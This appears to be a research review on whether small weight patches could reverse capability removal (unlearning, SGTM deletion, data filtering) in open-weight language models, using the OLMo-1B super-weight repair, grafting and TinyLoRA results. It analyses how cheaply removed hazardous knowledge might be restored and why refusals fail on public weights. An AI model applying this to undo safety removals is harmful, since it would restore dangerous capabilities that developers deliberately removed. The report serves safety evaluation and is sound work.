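# Grafting small patches onto open-weight models to undo capability removal

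## Capability removal and the proposed patch attack

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight language models. Once a model is released, its developer can't correct the copies in circulation or monitor how people use them, so some researchers try to make the model safe before release by removing a dangerous capability, such as detailed knowledge of virology. *Capability removal* is any intervention meant to leave a model without a given body of knowledge or skill. It differs from refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches the model to decline requests.

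Comments under a December 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, raised a possible weakness in capability removal. An attacker who has the weights might be able to work around the missing capability by grafting on a small patch that takes little compute to make, without rebuilding what the developer removed. No one appears to have published a test of this attack. The arguments for and against it rely on related experiments that repaired deliberately damaged models, added small patches to intact ones, or tried to bring back removed knowledge through further training.

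### Why refusals and filters fail once the weights are public

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter inputs and outputs and close the accounts of people who misuse it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe what happens to these measures when the weights are public. Input and output filters are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but a little further training removes them, and thousands of text models retrained for that purpose already circulate. The developer also cannot recall the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing over 3 million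 downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to refusals and classifiers hiding knowledge without removing it from the model. Capability removal aims to eliminate the knowledge itself, so if it succeeds, an attacker who disables the refusals gets a model that tries to comply but lacks the knowledge to do so.

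Removing a capability still gives only limited protection. A user can paste a textbook chapter into the prompt, and a model that lacks the knowledge can often answer from it. Casper and colleagues also write that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a practical defence can at best make this laborious. The forum proposal, if it is right, matters because it concerns how much effort is needed to undo the removal.

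### Weights, fine-tuning and loss

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses in that computation, and most of them are stored in large matrices. At each training step, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, and the training program calculates what small change to each weight would have improved the predictions (the gradient) and adjusts the weights accordingly. Pretraining is the first long training run, over a huge collection of text, and fine-tuning is any shorter run afterwards.

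The usual score is the loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity, $e^{L}$, expresses the loss in a form that is easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Capability removal aims for a high loss on the *forget set*, the data containing the knowledge to be removed, and a loss as low as before on the *retain set*, which represents everything else.

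### Three kinds of removal

*Unlearning* trains a finished model further so that it performs badly on the chosen topic. This takes less compute than a new pretraining run, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently reversed the best available methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Roland and colleagues found that a model treated with one such method, MaxEnt, recovered almost to the level of a model trained on all the data. They concluded that MaxEnt had taught the model to suppress the knowledge without removing it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes a more precise method but reports that fine-tuning the full weights reverses it too. *Suppression* means that a model no longer shows knowledge its weights still hold, so a patch needs to add very little to restore the capability.

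Deletion takes more planning, because the developer must first confine the knowledge to parameters that can be removed, which is called *knowledge localisation*. The developer reserves a small share of the parameters and lets text on the dangerous topic update only those. The developer switches them off on ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them, and finally sets them to zero (*ablation*). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed the version discussed in the forum exchange, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Roland and colleagues give each dangerous domain a separate, removable module.

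*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes a variant for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Gradients from hazardous text reach only certain target experts and the router. On general text, the method sets the router's scores for the target experts to minus infinity so that it can never pick them, and the hazardous knowledge in the ordinary experts is supposed to decay from disuse. The attention layers, the embeddings and the experts that all tokens share stay frozen. Any knowledge of the topic already in those parts would presumably survive the deletion, and a patch could draw on it.

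*Data filtering* leaves texts on the topic out of pretraining so that the model never learns from them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained Anthropic models from scratch without it. The margin by which the models beat random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent. Labelling the text accurately is difficult. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of the target text at a precision of 44 per cent, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. Using it removes over 8 per cent of the training data. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favourable for filtering whole fields of science and unfavourable for filtering niche topics and simple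 tendencies such as toxicity.

The main argument for deletion over filtering is that labelling has errors. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. Under localisation, unlabelled text on the topic still tends to update mostly the reserved parameters, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from that text.

### The proposal on the forum

The post, dated 13 December 2025, is by a recent graduate with a laptop and no GPU. He or she had broken the small open model OLMo-1B by setting one weight to zero, then recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance by training an addition to a single row of one matrix. A commenter asked whether the same method could reverse the ablation in Anthropic's SGTM paper, then newly released, since the repair did not seem to rely on the original information, which Anthropic claims to have destroyed.

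The author thought that SGTM might indeed be less permanent than Anthropic believed, arguing that it defends against repairing the damage but that an attacker could instead bypass it by grafting on a "cheap, sparse patch". The author offered this as a hypothesis, had no GPU cluster to test it on, and suggested that the reader continue the work. The comments contain no experiment.

A patch adds a change $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$, giving $W' = W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ depends on few trained numbers. In a sparse patch, most entries of $\Delta$ are zero. In a low-rank patch (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation), every entry of $W$ may change, but $\Delta$ is the product of two thin matrices, and the attacker trains only those. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 16.8 million entries, a rank-1 patch has 8,192 trained numbers. A patch to one row has 4,096 and is both sparse and low-rank.

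### Reconstruction and bypass

The proposal depends on the difference between reconstruction, which restores what the developer removed, and a bypass, which produces the same behaviour by another route. Consider a toy network with one input, $x$, and two internal units, the first carrying $x$ and the second carrying $2x$. The output multiplies the first unit by 3 and the second by 0, so it equals $3x$. If the developer deletes the 3 by setting that weight to 0, the output is always 0. Reconstruction changes the weight back to 3. A bypass leaves it at 0 and raises the other weight from 0 to 1.5, which fully restores the old behaviour because $1.5 \times 2x = 3x$. Checking only the deleted weight would not reveal the bypass, since that weight is still 0.

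The bypass works here only because the second unit still carries $x$. If the developer had silenced both units, no choice of output weights would help. The attacker also has to find the value 1.5, which takes only one correct input-output pair in this toy case. A body of knowledge consists of thousands of facts, and a patch can restore each one, such as the name of a protein, only if it survives elsewhere in the network or is supplied by the attacker's training data.

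The claim that SGTM guards against reconstruction but leaves the bypass open also has a problem. Shilov and colleagues attacked their own model by fine-tuning all its parameters on an even mixture of forget and retain text. This training changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, including through any bypass, and nothing in it pulls them back towards their old values. Nobody has tested whether a patch with few trained parameters could achieve the same result with fewer resources, but that is a narrower gap than the comment suggests.

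### What the attacker has, and what the attack costs

The attacker is assumed to have the weights. *The Tokens Remember* (2026), on leaks from open models after editing or unlearning, also assumes this and compares attacks by whether they need the model as it was before the removal. This criterion is awkward for the forum proposal because the OLMo repair trained its patch to imitate the outputs of the undamaged model, the *teacher*. A developer who removes a capability for safety will publish only the model that lacks it. The intact version may well exist, since one SGTM run produces both and Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledgeable one for trusted users, but an attacker who obtained it would not need a patch. Another model that covers the topic could act as teacher, but the attacker could then use that model directly unless it is weaker overall or available only behind a company's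 filters.

Without a teacher, the attacker needs texts on the topic. These are easy to find for general biology and perhaps much harder for the material that worries governments. Casper and colleagues leave open whether finding data is a serious bottleneck. They are more definite about computing power, and say that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars even against models that resist thousands of fine-tuning steps. If so, a smaller patch mostly saves computing power, which is already cheap, and would make the attack much easier only if it also reduced the amount of data needed.

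Three measures of cost recur in the experiments, and they do not move together:

- *Parameters trained* gives the size of the patch. A small patch is cheap on this count by construction, yet every training step still runs the text through the whole model.
- *Tokens* gives the amount of text that the attacker must find and process, including repeats when the same text goes through more than once.
- *Steps* gives the number of updates, and means little without the batch size. One step in the attack by Shilov and colleagues takes in 260,000 tokens of forget text, so a hundred steps come to 26 million. The OLMo repair ran for 400 steps, with two short passages in each.

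### Why the yardstick is a model that never learned the topic

If a patch restores a removed capability, that does not by itself show that the patch bypassed the removal, because fine-tuning can also teach a topic to a model that was never trained on it. Roland and colleagues did this deliberately with an 800-million-parameter model whose training data left out four domains, including virology and cybersecurity. They added the domains through low-rank patches, using roughly 40 million tokens of text for each. On those domains, the patched models outperformed models that simply had the same text in their training data. Nothing had been removed from the original model, so the patches could not have worked by bypassing a removal.

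The fair test therefore applies the same patch, with the same data and number of steps, to two models, one that has had the topic removed and one that never learned it. If the first recovers after 1 million tokens and the second needs 10 million, the removal left something behind that lets the attacker use a tenth of the data. If both need 10 million, the removal worked as well as never teaching the topic. Researchers who work on defenses accept this standard. Shilov and colleagues treat a perfectly filtered model as the ideal and do not expect SGTM to beat it, and *TULIP* (2026), a paper on unlearning, also treats a model that never saw the forget data as the goal.

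Such a model already has some of what it needs to answer correctly, though. *TULIP* grafted internal states from a model that had learned certain facts into one that had not. From a certain layer on, the second model turned those states into the right answers as well as the first did. It already had the machinery for stating the facts and lacked only the part that forms them, which may be one reason why teaching such a model is easier than one would guess.

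A baseline model that has never learned the topic is hard to obtain in practice because real filters miss some of the text. A model trained on leaky filtered data has already learned part of the topic and relearns the rest faster, which makes other removal methods look better by comparison. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half their data, their modules beat data filtering at removal for roughly this reason, as the filtered model had trained on all the unlabeled topic text. The two models being compared should also have equal general capability, since a weaker one may relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to the removal. Even a removal that matches the baseline gives the developer very little protection if tens of dollars' worth of fine-tuning can teach the topic to a model that never knew it.

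## Experiments that repair deliberately damaged models

The repair that inspired the forum proposal began with the fact that some large language models contain a single weight whose deletion leaves them unable to write a sentence, even though zeroing thousands of other weights often does little harm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this weight a *super weight* in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*.

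### Super weights

For every token, a language model passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from layer to layer. OLMo-1B has 16 layers, and its hidden state has 2,048 numbers. Each layer computes something and adds it to the list. One part of the layer, the MLP, expands the hidden state into 8,192 internal values, $h_1$ to $h_{8192}$, and then uses a matrix called the down-projection to turn them back into 2,048 numbers. Each row of this matrix produces one of those numbers:

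$$y_r=\sum_{k=1}^{8192} W_{rk}\,h_k$$

Super weights sit in down-projections, mostly in early layers. There, an unusually large weight multiplies an internal value that is already unusually large. Their product dominates the sum, so $y_r$ is very large. Later layers add to the hidden state rather than overwrite it, so this value stays in the same coordinate through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt.

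Yu and colleagues zeroed one such weight in Llama-7B. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and completion tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy by less than one point. They also zeroed the super weight and then put the enormous number back at the layer where it first appears. This recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also do something else, presumably through its smaller effect on other tokens.

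The damaged models tend to predict common function words and punctuation. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B assigned "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent. The damage seems to affect how the model turns any of its stored knowledge into a confident prediction.

It is less clear how widespread super weights are. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in five models, where perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more. In five others, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the two largest down-projection weights changed almost nothing. But they chose those weights by size rather than by the activation spikes that Yu and colleagues use, so they may have missed some super weights. *Unveiling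 Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern at a larger scale, where a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on a very small set of experts.

### The repair of OLMo-1B

Yu and colleagues' published directory of super weights lists two for OLMo-1B, both in row 1,764 of the down-projection in layer 1, at columns 1,710 and 8,041. The forum author zeroed only the one at column 1,710. Perplexity on a slice of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884.3. Given a prompt that placed Paris in France and stopped before naming Tokyo's location, the broken model put Tokyo in the ocean and then repeated itself.

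The author then froze every weight and added a single trainable row to the matrix:

$$W' = W_{\text{broken}} + e_{\text{row}} \otimes \Delta_{\text{row}}$$

Here $e_{\text{row}}$ is a list of 2,048 numbers with a 1 in position 1,764 and zeros elsewhere, so the formula adds $\Delta_{\text{row}}$ to row 1,764 and leaves the other rows unchanged. The patch has 8,192 trained numbers, or 0.0006 per cent of the model's 1.28 billion.

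Training a patch to imitate a teacher, as the author did, is called distillation. At each position in the text, both the intact model and the patched one computed a probability for every possible next token $v$. The training program adjusted the patch to shrink the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, $p$ from the intact model and $q$ from the patched one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

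The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. The 400 training steps covered about 400 WikiText-2 passages twice. The whole project took about 16 hours on the laptop.

| OLMo-1B | Loss | Perplexity | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.86 | 17.4 | 0 |
| One weight zeroed | 7.97 | 2,884.3 | 5.03 |
| One weight zeroed, row patch added | 3.23 | 25.2 | 0.37 |

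The "93 per cent recovery" is the share of the added loss that the patch took away:

$$\frac{7.97-3.23}{7.97-2.86}=\frac{4.74}{5.11}\approx 0.93$$

The patched model's loss is still 0.37 higher than the original's. Since perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss, its perplexity is about 45 per cent higher ($e^{0.37}\approx 1.45$). For comparison, Subramanian and colleagues measured a WikiText-2 perplexity of 13.09 for the intact OLMo-1B and 9.59 for OLMo-7B, a gap of 0.31 in loss. The test settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but the repaired model seems to be further from the intact 1B model than the intact 1B model is from OLMo-7B, which is more than five times its size.

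The percentage looks good because the damage was large. Removing a topic would raise the loss on that topic by much less than 5. If the loss rose from 2.0 to 2.4, a patch that left a gap of 0.37, the same as in the OLMo repair, would recover only 7 or 8 per cent of the damage.

### Did the patch bypass the damage?

The author expected training to restore the missing weight but concluded that the result was something else, mainly because the cosine similarity between the patch and the original row was about 0.13. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The patch was also much larger than what it replaced. Its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 3.01, compared with 1.14 for the whole original row.

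The patch's length is the stronger evidence that it did more than restore the missing weight. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the largest weights in OLMo-1B have a magnitude of about 0.83, so a patch that only restored the missing weight could not have been much longer than that.

The cosine says less than it appears to, because it doesn't exclude a partial restoration. Suppose that the missing weight was 0.8 and the patch had an entry of 0.56 in its place, so that 70 per cent of the old value was back. If the other entries of the patch bore no relation to the original row, the cosine similarity would be

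$$\frac{0.56\times 0.8}{3.01\times 1.14}\approx 0.13$$

which is the reported figure. The patch's own value at column 1,710 would settle the matter better than any comparison of whole rows.

A further test suggests that a good part of the repair did come from a bypass. The author kept only the 16 largest entries of the patch, set the others to zero, and saw performance drop markedly. A restored weight of 0.56 would probably have been among the 16, so if it had accounted for most of the repair, the trimmed patch should have performed better. The test also limits what "sparse" can mean in the forum proposal, because the patch is confined to one row of one matrix but isn't sparse within that row.

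Zeroing the weight removed one term, $W_{1764,1710}\,h_{1710}$, from output number 1,764. The patch adds $\sum_k \Delta_k h_k$ to the same output number. Any $\Delta$ that makes this sum track the missing term across ordinary text will repair the model, and with 8,192 internal values, many of which rise and fall together, there must be many such patches. The toy network in the previous section was a smaller version of this, in which a second unit carried the same signal and could take over. The patch is a bypass in that the original weight stays at zero, but it runs through the same layer and output number, which is a more modest result than another region of the network taking over the function.

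The other super weight in row 1,764 may have made the repair easier, because it stayed intact throughout and a patch to that row could enlarge it. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed both weights, perplexity rose about 3,700-fold, compared with 166-fold in the forum experiment. No one seems to have tried the row patch on the model with both weights zeroed.

The training method may also partly explain why the repair spread over many entries. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's gradient so that all weights move at a similar pace. In an appendix, Subramanian and colleagues argue that the gradient at a super weight is far larger than at its neighbours, and that optimisers like Adam cancel out this difference. If the forum author used Adam, the training would have tended to spread the change over many entries even though one entry was enough.

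Networks can compensate for some damage without further training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that when researchers ablate single attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on other tokens, later components change their behaviour and make up some of the loss. The amount of compensation varies a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeds the loss. This makes bypasses in general more plausible. Super weights are an unusual case, because any compensation for removing them is far too weak to keep the model working.

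### From a repair to an attack

The repair used an intact teacher model, so a few hundred passages provided much more information than their text alone would have. Ordinary text gives one correct next token at each position, while the teacher gives a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. An attacker trying to restore a removed capability would normally have no such teacher.

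The author could have trained the same patch on the text alone. This might well have worked, because training on almost any English text discourages a broken model from repeating "the ocean". It would have been a much better test of the attack than the experiment with the teacher, and would have needed no more resources. It is less clear whether text alone would work for a removed topic, since the text would have to supply the missing knowledge as well as correct the model's output.

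The kind of damage matters at least as much as the teacher. After the repair, the model again put Tokyo in Japan. A few hundred Wikipedia passages, acting through one row of one matrix, are unlikely to have taught it that. The fact was presumably in the other 1.28 billion weights all along, and the patch restored the access that the model had lost with the missing weight. This is a fair analogy for a model whose unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, but it fails if the developer deleted the parameters that held the knowledge, because there may be nothing left to access.

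The author tentatively proposed that the weight serves marine concepts, because the words on which the broken and intact models disagreed most included lobster, crab, molluscs and the North Sea, and the broken model sometimes produced strings of "mar". This seems doubtful, because the super activation appears whatever the prompt, and the shift towards function words that Yu and colleagues found is unrelated to the sea. The word "lobster" may also have come from the test text, since the validation portion of WikiText-2 opens with an article on the European lobster.

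The experiment also damaged only one weight. Restoring its original value, which anyone can look up in the public weights, would have repaired the model completely. The patch was tiny compared with the model but 8,192 times as large as the damage. Deleting 1 per cent of a model with a billion parameters removes 10 million weights, about 1,200 times as many as the patch contained, and their old values are not public. The experiment does not show how the size of a working patch grows with the number of weights removed.

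The author presented the work as a proof of concept, and it covers only one model, one damaged weight and one source of text for both training and testing. The most useful missing control is a patch to a different row. If patching a randomly chosen row had repaired the model equally well, the case for a bypass would be far stronger, and an attacker wouldn't need to know where the damage was. If only row 1,764 worked, the repair depended on a location that the author took from a published directory. Someone attacking an ablated model might find the location without a directory, because a block of exact zeros is easy to spot. A developer could hide it, though, by removing those rows and columns from the matrices.

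### Training only the most important weights

The title of the study by Subramanian and colleagues, with its "failure of selective training", sounds like a rebuttal of the OLMo repair. They asked whether the weights that matter most are also the best ones to train. Starting from intact OLMo models, they trained small sets of weights on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions with four choices each, and froze everything else. Their results for OLMo-1B were:

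| What they trained | Numbers trained | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| "Super weight" positions | 100 to 8,192 | 25–26% |
| The same positions and their neighbours | 900 to 36,864 | 25–26% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank patch to the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Random guessing gives about 25 per cent, so training the supposedly important positions destroyed the model's ability to answer. OLMo-7B also fell, from 73.3 to about 26 per cent. Subramanian and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that a feedback loop caused the collapse. In their account, a large weight multiplies a large activation, so a small change to the weight shifts the output a lot, which produces a large error and then another large change. All their runs used the same learning rate, which scales each update, and a lower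 one might have avoided the collapse.

The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The results for random positions and for the low-rank patch each come from a single run. For a low-rank patch to the attention matrices, the paper reports 66.88 per cent in one table and an average of 62.90 per cent over ten runs in another, with a standard deviation of only 0.45 points. Since the figure for one method differs by four points between tables, a gap of similar size between two methods doesn't mean much. The fall to 25 per cent is too large for this discrepancy to matter.

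However, it is unclear what collapsed, because the paper is inconsistent about which weights it trained. The methods section describes ranking all weights by magnitude and training between 100 and 8,192 of the largest. According to the limitations section, the training experiments used the coordinates from Yu and colleagues, who list only two for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B. Those lists are too short to supply 8,192 positions, so most of the positions must be merely large weights, and the paper's own deletion tests show that large weights aren't necessarily super weights.

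Even at face value, the result neither replicates nor refutes the forum repair. The OLMo models in this study were intact, so their super weights already had good values and nearly any change was harmful. In the broken model, the value at column 1,710 was wrong, so training that position alone could repair the model by restoring the old value. The training objectives also differed, since Subramanian and colleagues trained on answers to a few thousand science questions, while the forum author trained on the complete output probabilities of an intact model. A full row also has 8,192 entries, but they are not the same positions as the 8,192 largest weights. The row contains both super weights and 8,190 other entries that can change along with them.

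The result with random positions is more relevant to the forum proposal. A patch that changed 4,096 scattered weights improved an intact model's score without a teacher. Sparse patches can therefore improve an intact model, at least by a few points on questions it could mostly answer already.

### Repairs that need no gradients

Two other methods repair damaged models without training a patch. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) damaged a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers, by overwriting eight rows of the down-projection in layer 30 with random numbers whose spread was 200 times that of the matrix's normal entries. The damaged copy answered none of 200 held-out mathematics problems. The intact model then acted as editor and was told only that some values were corrupt. It could run Python code on the damaged weights and request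 up to 20 test runs of the damaged copy, but the software blocked gradients and optimisers.

The editor's code compared the largest entry of each output matrix with the median entry. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The editor then capped every weight at 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy rose from 0 to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the intact model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55 per cent, so the editor had found the fault, but its unnecessary edits to the other matrices lowered accuracy by 22 points. The repair also helped on six image benchmarks, where the copy regained 83 per cent of the intact model's accuracy. The smaller models in the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, repaired nothing.

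The calibration runs suggest that the fault was interference from very large values in eight rows, and that shrinking those values was enough to repair it. This is a simpler explanation than another bypass, which would also account for the repaired values being uncorrelated with the originals. Before the main experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote the same rows with weaker noise. At 20 times the normal spread, the model scored 70.8 per cent on a set of easy problems, against 69.8 per cent undamaged, so losing the original rows hardly mattered. After the repair, the largest entry in those rows was 0.108, just under 10 times the normal spread and well inside the range already shown to be harmless. The same repair would not undo capability removal, which leaves something missing that capping values cannot supply.

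In this repair, unlike the forum repair, the intact model contributed only its ability to reason about the problem. It supplied no target outputs or weight values. The editing session returned data only from the damaged copy, and none of its code opened the original weights, although nothing blocked it from doing so. Another capable model could presumably do this reasoning, so this is the only repair in the group that an attacker might attempt without the original. The attacker would still need questions with known answers on the removed topic to tell whether an edit had worked.

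Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a more common kind of damage. Fine-tuning a model for one task often makes it worse at others. Training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions, for example, sharply reduced its accuracy in mathematics. Their method, DG-Hard, takes the weights from before and after fine-tuning and works on the difference, one matrix at a time:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

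Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with a size called its singular value. Abro and Tahir assume that a few large pieces hold what the model learned for the new task, and that the many small ones are mostly noise from training in small batches and cause the collateral damage. DG-Hard discards every piece of $\Delta$ whose singular value falls below a threshold, about 2.86 times the median singular value for a square matrix, and adds the rest to $W_{\text{base}}$. It needs no data or training and takes minutes on one GPU.

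The researchers tested DG-Hard on 14 fine-tuned models, made from two base models and seven tasks, using nine benchmarks outside the training task. Fine-tuning had lowered the score by three points or more in 30 of the 126 pairs of model and benchmark. DG-Hard recovered 80.9 per cent of that loss on average, and kept 73.1 per cent of the incidental gains on other benchmarks and 97.3 per cent of the accuracy on the target task. Simply averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning recovered 76.3 per cent of the loss but kept only 55.8 per cent of the incidental gains.

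DG-Hard requires more than any of the other repairs because it needs every weight of the intact model. It could help an attacker only in the unusual case where a developer released a model with the dangerous knowledge and later a better version without it, and the attacker wants both the knowledge and the improvements.

Even then, DG-Hard might fail on an unlearned model. Abro and Tahir treat lost capabilities as an accidental side effect of training, which is why the damage ends up among the small pieces. Unlearning deliberately trains the model to lose capabilities, so by the same reasoning the forgetting would be in the large pieces, which DG-Hard keeps.

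## How small a working patch can be

The row that repaired OLMo-1B had 8,192 trained numbers. Other researchers have improved a model's test scores by training far fewer, in one case 13, which makes the forum proposal look more plausible. But in those experiments the model probably already had most of what it needed. A patch that supplies missing facts has to be large enough to store them, and published measurements can be used to estimate how much a patch of a given size can store.

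### Model grafting

The idea of grafting a small set of weights comes from research on where models keep their skills. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how few of those changes account for the new skill. They took a model's parameters before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and after it, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and combined them using a mask $\gamma$ that has a 0 or a 1 for each parameter:

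$$\bar\theta=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Where the mask $\gamma$ is 1, a parameter takes its fine-tuned value, and elsewhere it keeps its pretrained value. This is the same as adding $\gamma\odot(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})$ to the pretrained parameters, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A graft with few ones in its mask is therefore a sparse patch.

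No one could try every possible mask on a model with 100 million parameters. Panigrahi and colleagues started from a mask $\gamma_{\text{base}}$ that selects the few parameters that moved most during fine-tuning. They then gave each parameter a score $S$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a number between 0 and 1, and used it to revise the mask:

$$\gamma=\gamma_{\text{base}}\odot(1-\sigma(S))+(1-\gamma_{\text{base}})\odot\sigma(S)$$

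A parameter stays in or out of the mask, as it started, if $\sigma(S)$ is near 0, and switches if it is near 1. The scores initially flip almost nothing, and 100 gradient steps then adjust them to lower the task loss, which keeps the final mask small. At the smallest sizes, the most-moved parameters did much worse without this search.

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, an older and fairly small language model, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. When the training sets were large, a graft of at most 0.01 per cent of the parameters, fewer than 8,500, kept over 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy. GPT-2 needed 0.05 per cent. Measuring retained accuracy this way slightly overstates how well the grafts work, because guessing alone gets some answers right. On a two-way test of whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy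 fell from 88.0 to 84.7 per cent, so the graft kept about 91 per cent of the original margin over guessing.

To get the mask, an attacker would first need a model that has already been fine-tuned in full. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained only the masked parameters in the original model, the results were mostly as good or better, so training a few thousand parameters is enough for someone who knows which ones to train. They left open how to find those parameters without the fine-tuned model. Their sparse grafts also failed on models fine-tuned with AdamW, a version of Adam, unless the training penalised the total movement of the weights. This fits the suspicion that Adam helped to spread the OLMo repair over many entries.

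A patch that isn't sparse may not require knowing where in the model to make changes. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which 200 trained numbers, spread across RoBERTa by a random projection, reached 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's performance on a paraphrase recognition test.

In all of these tasks the model chooses between a few labels, and a model trained on a great deal of text presumably already represents whether a review is favourable. The grafts also depended heavily on the rest of the network. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the parameters outside the mask to zero instead of their original values, the skill disappeared, even with masks that kept 90 per cent of the model.

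### Grafting new facts

Sorting reviews requires very little factual knowledge. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, applied a similar method to facts. They fine-tuned Gemma, Llama 3, GPT2-XL and Pythia-2.8B on 1,000 invented film records, including which actors starred together. They then ran the original model with some of its weight matrices swapped for the fine-tuned versions, and the choice of matrices could change from token to token:

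$$\tilde\theta_c(t)=\gamma_c(t)\,\theta_c^{\text{ft}}+(1-\gamma_c(t))\,\theta_c^{\text{pre}}$$

Here $c$ is a weight matrix, $t$ is a position in the text, and $\gamma_c(t)$ is 0 or 1.

Nief and colleagues used prompts that name one actor and stop just before the co-star's name. They measured how often the right name was among the five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer worked nearly as well as using them throughout. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost no right answers. They infer that the network can add a new fact to the hidden state while processing the first actor's name ("enrichment") or look it up at the last token ("recall"), and that sometimes one of the two is enough.

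A model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't complete "B starred with A". To find out which matrices perform the recall, researchers trained one copy of each model on a single direction and another on both, so the first copy learned the form of the task but not the answers. In Gemma and Llama 3, the first copy recovered most of the answers when it used, at the last token, the second copy's MLPs and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the network. The other attention weights made little difference. Both copies could do the task, but the facts had to come from a model that had learned them.

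These grafts were large. In a model with a few billion parameters, the MLPs in a quarter of the layers contain hundreds of millions of weights. Nief and colleagues swapped whole matrices to find where 1,000 new facts were stored, and didn't look for the fewest entries that would work.

### A patch with 13 numbers

The smallest patches that work come from mathematics. Even at rank 1, an ordinary low-rank patch to all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trained numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got below this minimum with a method called TinyLoRA, which reuses the structure of the matrix it changes:

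$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the largest rank-1 pieces of $W$, and the main experiments used the two largest. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$, which many weight matrices can share. The patch can therefore only strengthen, weaken or mix directions that are already prominent in the weights.

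Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the update makes the better solutions more likely. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions, reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120.

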